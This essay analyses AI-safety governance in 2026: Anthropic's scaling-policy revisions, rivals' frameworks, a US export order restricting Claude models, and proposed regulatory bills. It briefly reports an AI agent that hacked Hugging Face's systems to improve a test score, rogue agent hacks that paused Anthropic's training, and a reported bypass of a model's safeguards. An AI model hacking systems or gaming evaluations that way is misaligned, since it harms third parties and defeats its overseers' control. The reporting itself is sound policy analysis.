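By early 2026 Anthropic was struggling to tell whether its models had reached another threshold. Under version 2.2 of its policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, the company had to show how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but admitted that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, and two weeks later it removed the threshold in version 3.0.

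| | Before version 3.0 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if safeguards were not ready, subject to the exception | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations that depend on its rivals |
| Protection against theft by states | Anthropic was expected to achieve it for more capable models | Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one at an entry-level researcher's work | One threshold, at a doubling of the pace of AI progress |
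| ASL-3 safeguards | In force since May 2025 | Kept |
| Internal controls | A Responsible Scaling Officer and a channel for reporting violations | Kept |
| Public risk assessment | Reports on particular models and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Safety goals | Safeguards tied to thresholds | A public Roadmap of nonbinding goals |

Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy and added the risk that an AI system might sabotage sensitive systems it can access. The company stopped specifying safeguards more than one level ahead.

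The two remaining promises to delay appear in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Both concern "highly capable" models, which could greatly accelerate the work of top research teams. If Anthropic is about to develop such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Anthropic used to start from strict requirements that it could loosen because of its rivals, but it now starts from looser ones that it will tighten if it has a clear lead or its rivals are also careful.

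In a close race, the two promises might never apply. Anthropic would not have the clear lead that the first requires, and a single careless competitor would be enough to cancel the second.

Risk Reports cover all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In each report, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that rivals already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to oversee the company, must also approve the report.

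Anthropic has met some of the Roadmap's goals. By April 2026 it had launched a set of ambitious security research projects and completed an internal report on its data retention policies. A harder goal was to find more ways past its weapons filters than all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence that it could do this, but it met the goal in October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. These results give some support to Karnofsky's argument that people work harder towards achievable goals, though Anthropic chose the goals and judged the results.

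### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic (2026) explained that it could not tell clearly enough when a model had crossed a threshold, that the US government had become less interested in safety rules, and that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this was weak evidence of whether they had crossed a threshold. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

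The "grey zone" that Karnofsky described is therefore partly a problem of timing, because better science would narrow it only if researchers could finish their studies before the next model arrived. Karnofsky felt pressure to place models below the higher thresholds, though he did not think it had led Anthropic to any unreasonable decisions. If he is right about the pressure, attaching a strict consequence to a measurement can make that measurement less reliable.

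Karnofsky and the policy differ on why pausing alone would fail. Version 3.0 attributes this to a "collective action problem", in which each company would stop if the others did. Karnofsky rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two companies does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would gain from an agreement to pause. This happens if, for example, each values racing alone at 4, both pausing at 3, both racing at 2, and pausing alone at 1. But if one company expects to win and values both racing at 3 and both pausing at 2, it will refuse the agreement. Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind the leaders would refuse to agree to a pause.

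The distinction affects what a company should do. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to stop if others stop could start a negotiation. If a rival prefers to race, only a law or other outside pressure would work.

An agreement has since come to look more plausible, at least between the leaders. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Some OpenAI researchers signed a petition that went further. Altman's remark does not prove Karnofsky wrong, because Karnofsky had allowed that the situation could change and had not named the companies he had in mind.

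Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because it dropped the promise to pause, but came to view it more favourably. They compared three choices. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception, but it would then have been tempted to argue that it was adding little to the existing risk, even if that was untrue. They preferred the third choice, which was to drop the promise openly and publish more information.

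They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a company that breaks a promise to pause attracts far more attention than one that publishes a worrying report and carries on. They also noted that Anthropic had let many people believe the promise was firmer than it was. They argued that if collective action was the real problem, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation. It could also have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, which would have cost little and needed no cooperation from rivals.

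### Similar exceptions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

By the time Anthropic rewrote its framework, eleven other companies had adopted similar ones, and Williams and Freund worried that some would weaken theirs in response. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written allowances for their rivals' actions into their frameworks.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer creates or releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions make the exception narrower than Anthropic's 2024 exception, which applied as soon as a rival was on course to pass a threshold. But if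 the other developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could keep very few and still have stronger ones.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 is less definite. The company describes some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, because they would do little good unless others adopted them too, and says its own adoption may depend on what others do. Anthropic took a similar position five months later. All three leading developers had therefore made their strictest safeguards depend in some way on their competitors, before or during the period when they expected to need them.

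### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research several times since February 2026. Version 3.0 set the threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Some readers were unsure whether this meant doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress.

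Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example of what doubling the pace of progress would mean. If companies normally use three times as much compute each year and make their methods three times as efficient, the combined improvement is 3 × 3 = 9-fold a year. Doubling the pace would mean achieving two years' improvement, 9 × 9 = 81-fold, in one year. The threshold also requires that automation plausibly caused much of the increase and that the trend seem likely to accelerate further. Anthropic added that it would not count a case in which AI greatly sped up research but other factors held the overall pace steady. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

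In May, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, found that the first Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the evidence came from a staff survey, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk.

Anthropic gave METR much more access for the next report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the private version. The two figures are consistent, but a reader of the public report could easily have assumed a wider margin.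 Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. However, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold by itself. In February Karnofsky had written that reaching an earlier version of this threshold could have forced a pause or slowdown under the old policy. The new policy requires Anthropic to pursue security research, keep and examine records of its AI development, test its models and safeguards, and report on all this with outside review. Anthropic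 does not have to stop unless one of the two promises about competitors applies.

Anthropic announced an unwelcome finding within nine months of dropping the promise to pause, which supports Karnofsky's prediction that the company would become more honest about risk. The new policy may have made the disclosure easier, but securities law may also have encouraged it. Anthropic disclosed the finding in a prospectus for investors, and the law penalises companies that mislead people in such documents. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

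Readers also cannot check the finding. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Competition thus makes it hard for a company to pause and also leads it to keep its best evidence secret.

### Restraint that no policy required

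In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave access to selected organisations that could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's policy did not require it to withhold the model, because the policy's thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but not hacking. Earlier versions had listed cyber operations as a subject under assessment, without setting a threshold, and version 3.0 removed the listing.

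Discretion let Anthropic's executives narrow the launch because of a danger that the policy's writers had left out. But since the restriction rested on their judgement, the policy contained no test for when to lift it. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Both leading companies also interrupted training that summer. Altman said OpenAI had paused training after one of its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to improve its score on a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in July. In February, Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier company would significantly slow down because of a policy like Anthropic's.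 The companies did slow down for a time, but in response to actual incidents, which are easier to act on than an uncertain test result.

No incident prompted the next delay. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that safety work needed time to catch up with the models. On 30 November Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model for at least six weeks, until January, to allow more work on security and alignment, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models while it improved its protections against misuse, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

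Version 3.4 did not require this delay either. It leaves Anthropic free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, and free to resume. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that the company would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

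The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is small partly because researchers keep working during the delay and can use what they learn once training starts. But the estimate measures only lost time, and Amodei's stated aim was to improve security and alignment. Six weeks of useful work on these could reduce the risk even if the next dangerous capability arrived almost on schedule. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but argued on the group's behalf that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

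Other critics had already stopped trusting the company. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures. Anthropic's delay addresses part of this complaint, but the signers could reply that the company chose when to begin the delay and can choose when to end it.

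### How far a company will go alone

Supporters of binding rules can point out that Anthropic kept the commitments that let it stay competitive and rewrote the ones that could have required a pause before they took effect. The ASL-3 safeguards cost money and annoyed some customers, but they did not stop the company from competing, as a pause would have. Kydland and Prescott's account of time inconsistency would predict this, although Anthropic says that it also learned that its thresholds were badly designed. The evidence of ambiguous tests makes that explanation credible, but it also gives outsiders a reason to want someone other than the company to decide when a threshold needs changing.

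Supporters of discretion can reply that the old promise never produced a pause, while executives using their judgement held back one model and delayed the training of others. Nobody can know whether the executives would have done the same without years of public argument about thresholds. The record also covers only public restraint at a company founded by people worried about AI risk, so it cannot show what less worried executives would do with the same freedom.

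Amodei's own proposals give a rough idea of how much competition limits voluntary restraint. He wants a law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will for now wait 14 days on its own, as an experiment, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants for everyone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer inadequate almost beyond words. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. Both delays are modest because researchers can carry on with the previous model,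 which is only slightly worse.

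## What happened when the US government acted without specific rules

A government can stop a model without fearing that it will lose ground to a rival company. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. No statute specified when officials could restrict an AI model or what they had to prove first, so they used their own judgement and a power over exports.

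### The June export order

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards against its use for hacking. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed and more limited distribution. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes an unnamed person close to the company as saying that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before the release and received its approval.

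Another American company then warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to press reports cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 12 June the administration contacted Anthropic, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent it an "is-informed" letter. Such a letter requires its recipient to get an export licence for something it could previously do without one.

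Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to either model, even if that person lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to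 fix the problem, what would restore access, and who would decide.

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June that let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with the foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not restore access to Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This order was understandable because officials knew who the Mythos users were, whereas Fable 5 was open to the general public.

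The department partially reversed the restriction at the end of June, after roughly two and a half weeks of negotiation (S&P Global, 2026). Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that Anthropic had to explain and demonstrate the filters on Fable 5 over several difficult rounds before the administration accepted the model's release.

### The legal power and the reasons officials gave

The Commerce Department often sends is-informed letters to American firms that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. The letters usually concern particular buyers. The government does not publish them, but it often issues a public rule afterward. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of Anthropic's letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

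Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the department to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The letter also cited a regulation that allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

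Mayer Brown, a law firm, found weaknesses in both grounds. Customers use Fable 5 over the internet while the model stays on a server, and the department had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked the power. The military-intelligence regulation names particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from anywhere. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

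Officials gave different reasons to different people. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that foreign military intelligence services might use the models. Officials also told the company about the reported way around the safeguards, but Anthropic said it had received no detailed written evidence. It also said the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The public heard of the order from Anthropic and learned the reason given in the letter only after Reuters saw a copy three days later.

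Congress got a fuller account in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, testified at a House hearing. He would neither confirm nor deny a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed it to an evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department.

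Kessler also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. The four House members, however, had asked about a section of the 2018 act that, as they read it, requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology for control. Kessler's answer therefore fits the letter's second legal ground better than its first.

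### The case for the order and against it

The department acted within three days of Fable 5's release, which no legislature could have done. If the safeguards were as weak as officials feared, delay would have given hostile governments more time to use the model to find flaws in other people's software. A public explanation might also have taught more people how to get past the safeguards.

Just Security said that the department might have no option except private, one-off orders unless the government would consider broader safety regulation. Mayer Brown had doubts about the legal grounds but accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern. The order was also easy to undo, whereas the damage from a successful attack on a hospital or power company might not have been. An official unsure how bad the problem was could reasonably have decided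 to err on the side of a short shutdown.

These arguments are much stronger for the first few days than for the following two weeks. Once the models were off, officials had time to tell Anthropic exactly what it had to fix. Secrecy was a good reason to keep the method from the public, but it did little to justify withholding written evidence from the company that had built the model and would have to repair it. Members of Congress had offered to hear sensitive evidence in a classified meeting.

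The order also fitted the problem badly. Officials were worried about a weakness in one model's safeguards, but their power distinguished between people by nationality. As a result, American customers lost two models that the letter still allowed them to use. The officials had little of the flexibility that Aristotle valued, because they had to use a law written for other purposes, as in the 2008 rescue of AIG. Supporters of discretion can fairly say that an official with a better power might have ordered Anthropic to repair the filter and left the rest running.

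Such a power would not have resolved the complaint that the government singled out one company. The House members asked whether other models, including downloadable ones, had the same ability, and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard. Without a published test, outsiders could not tell whether the government acted because Anthropic's model was unusually dangerous or merely because the company was unpopular. Ten days before the letter, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) had said that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

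Two weeks later, the government also asked OpenAI to narrow the launch of GPT-5.6, which is some evidence against the suspicion of bias. But it made that request before OpenAI's launch, whereas it gave Anthropic an order, under threat of prosecution, after Anthropic's launch.

The order changed what other developers could expect from officials. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the officially voluntary path in the June executive order. Leicht thinks no sane developer will now risk simply releasing a frontier model. That may be good for safety, since officials will probably see new models earlier.

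But if the person who spoke to Reuters was right, Anthropic had already done what Kessler wanted and still lost its model three days later. New evidence can justify withdrawing an approval, and the reported weakness may have been new. An approval is still less useful to a developer if officials can withdraw it without saying what has changed, and a developer that expects this has less reason to tell officials about its problems. This is a version of the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described.

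Members of both parties told Kessler they would have preferred rules. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

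### The Pentagon and the two courts

People suspected a grudge because Anthropic had already fallen out with the administration. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of government work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

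In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

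The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because an official can have a real security concern about a company and also want to punish it for criticising the government. The California court objected to the punishment, and the appeals court accepted the security concern. A broad power lets an official act on both motives, and judges then have to work out how much each mattered.

The appeals court's reasoning would also seem to support designating OpenAI or Google, since any developer that trains and updates its own models can influence them. It provides no basis for choosing among suppliers. If the designation was a mistake, the dispute also shows how slowly courts correct one. More than eight months after the designation, Anthropic had won in one court and lost in another, while the June export order was largely over within three weeks of being issued.

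### An accord that leaves official power alone

The White House's first response, an accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, did not limit officials. Its formal title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, though Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

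Under its terms, Mascellino reported, an internal team and an outside auditor both check that a company's monitoring of its models works, and an independent board committee must make sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The accord's text mentions that the measures might become law. Until then, a developer could keep every promise in the accord and still receive a letter like the one Anthropic received.

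### A regulator modelled on Wall Street's

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different arrangement, a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by brokerage firms and oversees them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for deploying a model in the United States once the process had proved effective. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement.

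Hassabis's plan would give developers a regular procedure and put technical staff in charge of the tests. But *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, lists many things the plan leaves open. Companies that pay for a regulator may come to influence it. FINRA guards against this by having more public governors than industry governors, but public governors can acquire conflicts of interest too. Unlike FINRA, an AI body would also hold secrets from early access to every leading model, which would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

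The three specialists would fund the work of defining "safe" only with money from outside the industry, while AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment. This would help with independence, but testing methods would still be unsettled. No one had decided how a developer could challenge a bad result, either. An obvious model would be FINRA's, where a broker can appeal a penalty to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to a federal court.

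A review before release would not have removed the need for a decision in June. According to Reuters' source, the government had already tested Fable 5, and the reported weakness came to light afterwards. Someone would still need authority to act on a model that had passed its review.

### Two bills, and when a judge would be involved

Anthropic's own proposal became public on 16 October, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. To block a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other agency or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

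The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

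This rule specifies how much harm counts but not how likely it must be. Suppose a model created a 1% chance of a $100 billion cyberattack next month. The expected damage would be 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion, yet in 99 cases out of 100 nothing would happen. A judge would have to decide whether that was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, with few earlier cases for guidance.

Critics thought the draft protected Anthropic more than the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, and described the bill as the work of a company that a capricious administration had targeted. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft requires the judge to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. This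 is slightly overstated, because the judge would consider an order only after the department had shown a grave danger. But dangers above that threshold could differ enormously in size, and the draft does not require the judge to consider how large the danger is.

The draft would also require independent evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but they would need no licence, and developers could pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The department could never set standards for the evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Since the draft would also override some state AI laws, only Congress could strengthen the rules if they proved too weak. However, Hashim thought the draft had better provisions than its main rival on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. *Anthropic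 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic told lawmakers the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

That rival is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that the bill's duties grow with the size of the developer. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. The strictest duties would begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and would cover about five companies.

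Each of those companies would have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation. The verifier could see the company's unredacted records at any time and would judge whether its safeguards were good enough, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development or deployment, according to BillTrack50's summary of the bill. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers licensed verifiers to technical standards written into law because verifiers can change their methods as models improve. Licensing should also limit the race to the bottom that Bullock feared, as long as the government withdraws licences from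 lax verifiers.

| | Who could block a model | What they would have to show | How the developer could challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June export order | The Commerce Secretary | An emerging technology essential to national security, or an unacceptable risk of foreign military-intelligence use | By negotiating, or suing afterwards |
| Joint Commitment | Nobody outside the company | Nothing | No challenge needed |
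| FINRA-style body | The body, once participation became compulsory | Undecided, though it would test for dangerous abilities | Undecided |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from one of three causes | In court before any order, then on appeal |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | By suing afterwards, as with most federal orders |

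Under Anthropic's draft, Lutnick would probably have failed to shut down Fable 5 in June. He would have had to persuade a judge that the model's weakness could soon lead to a billion-dollar attack, while Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same flaws. If Anthropic was right, the court would have prevented a pointless shutdown, but if not, the model would have stayed in use while lawyers argued.

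The FRONTIER Act would require a more relevant finding than the export rules did, because an official would have to identify a catastrophic danger and could not rely on a customer's nationality. But the Secretary could act before a court heard the case, and a mistaken order could do most of its damage by then.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a middle course between rules and discretion. Under its plan, an emergency halt lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. For an order signed on Friday 12 June, the government would have had to go to court by the following Monday. Officials could still have acted quickly, which is the best argument for giving them discretion, and Anthropic would have learned within days what evidence the government had. The judge would still have needed technical help and some way to hear secret evidence.

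Congress may take a long time to choose. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technology had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Senate leaders have been negotiating a separate bill, but Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups want a larger government role in reviewing models. Leicht would rather Congress passed an imperfect law soon, and calls the FRONTIER Act the best idea in this Congress. He argues that informal control becomes harder to reverse the longer it lasts, and that laws passed during a crisis, such as the PATRIOT Act after the September 11 attacks, tend to give the executive more power. Following this advice is risky because both bills would override parts of state law. A weak federal act could remove stronger protections in California, New York or Illinois, and only Congress could restore them.

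## What military command shows about discretion

The officials who restricted Fable 5 in June 2026 acted quickly but had no agreed procedure for getting the fault repaired. Armed forces also let people make urgent decisions with poor information, but spend years preparing them. Under their doctrine of delegated judgement, called mission command, a superior states the aim and subordinates choose how to reach it.

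### From Prussia to modern doctrine

After Napoleon crushed the Prussian army in 1806, reformers such as Gerhard von Scharnhorst began educating its officers. Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, thinks the reformers provided only a starting point for mission command and dates the idea itself to 1858, though many accounts trace it directly to them. In December 1858 Prince William, the regent, told his generals to oppose "premature intervention by superiors", because officers who were always being corrected would never learn to act independently.

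Helmuth von Moltke, who had become chief of the general staff the year before, believed that no plan could be relied on after the first clash with the enemy's main force, so he wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders. Faster-firing rifles also made central control harder. Packed columns had become too vulnerable, and once troops spread out, a general could no longer see or direct them all. Opponents known as "normal-tacticians" wanted binding standard procedures because they feared that an army of independent officers would be unable to concentrate its firepower. The army's 1888 manual favoured independence, but officers kept arguing about it into the next century.

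American and British officers took up mission command late in the Cold War, when they were looking for ways to beat a larger Soviet army. NATO now defines it as a philosophy of "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution", in a passage quoted in *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*. The article warns that this could mean very little, since even the Russian army leaves execution to subordinates; the important difference is how much they may decide.

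The US Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019) gives seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. The commander's intent states the purpose of an operation and the result the commander wants, and is short enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. A mission order tells subordinates what to achieve and leaves the method to them. Disciplined initiative means following the plan until it no longer suits the situation, then acting to serve the intent and reporting as soon as possible. Risk acceptance includes backing subordinates who make honest mistakes in training.

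This doctrine requires subordinates to take the initiative and depart from their orders if they can't reach their commander or if an opportunity will vanish before they do. If there is time, they should ask first. Commanders also allow less freedom when the risk is high, the law is unclear, or the troops are poorly trained. In a helicopter assault, for example, the flight and landing need precise timing, but the ground fighting afterwards can follow a looser plan.

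### The bridge at Remagen

In March 1945 the American First Army was approaching the Rhine. *A Rhine Bridge at Remagen*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, reports that planners thought the area around Remagen the worst place to cross, because the river runs through a gorge there and the hills beyond have few roads. The 9th Armored Division's main task was to cross a smaller river, the Ahr. Its instructions for the railway bridge at Remagen were to "cut by fire", meaning to use artillery to stop the Germans from crossing.

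On 7 March a lieutenant saw from the woods above the town that the bridge was still standing. Brigadier General William Hoge, who commanded that part of the division, had been following his other column towards the Ahr, and raced across country to look. He thought he would probably lose a platoon if the Germans blew up the bridge while his men were on it, and might lose a battalion if they waited until his men had crossed. But the Allies might gain a bridge over the Rhine, and Hoge ordered his men to take it.

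Hoge had no written order to capture the bridge, and doing so departed from the plan, but he had good reason to think his superiors would want it. His division commander had mentioned the possibility. The day before, First Army headquarters had ruled that troops should capture Rhine bridges wherever they could. Everyone above Hoge wanted the bridge captured, though almost nobody had expected it to happen.

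The Germans at the bridge were working under much stricter rules. After an American bomb accidentally set off the demolition charges on a bridge at Cologne, the high command had ordered engineers not to place explosives until the front was within eight kilometres. The officer responsible for the area also had to give the demolition order in writing. At Remagen that officer had arrived only that morning, and he held back because a German artillery unit still hoped to cross. An engineer captain blew a crater in the approach road on his own initiative. He was then on his way to get the order to destroy the bridge when a tank shell knocked him unconscious for 15 minutes.

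When the Germans finally tried to destroy the bridge, the main circuit failed and the emergency charge was too weak to bring it down. The Americans ran across. The rule about written orders was only part of the reason the Germans lost the bridge, but it shows how a rule written after one accident can make a different accident more likely. A US Army history of the campaign treats the capture, which resulted from a brigadier's decision, as one reason the Allied generals changed their plan and put more weight on the advance through southern Germany.

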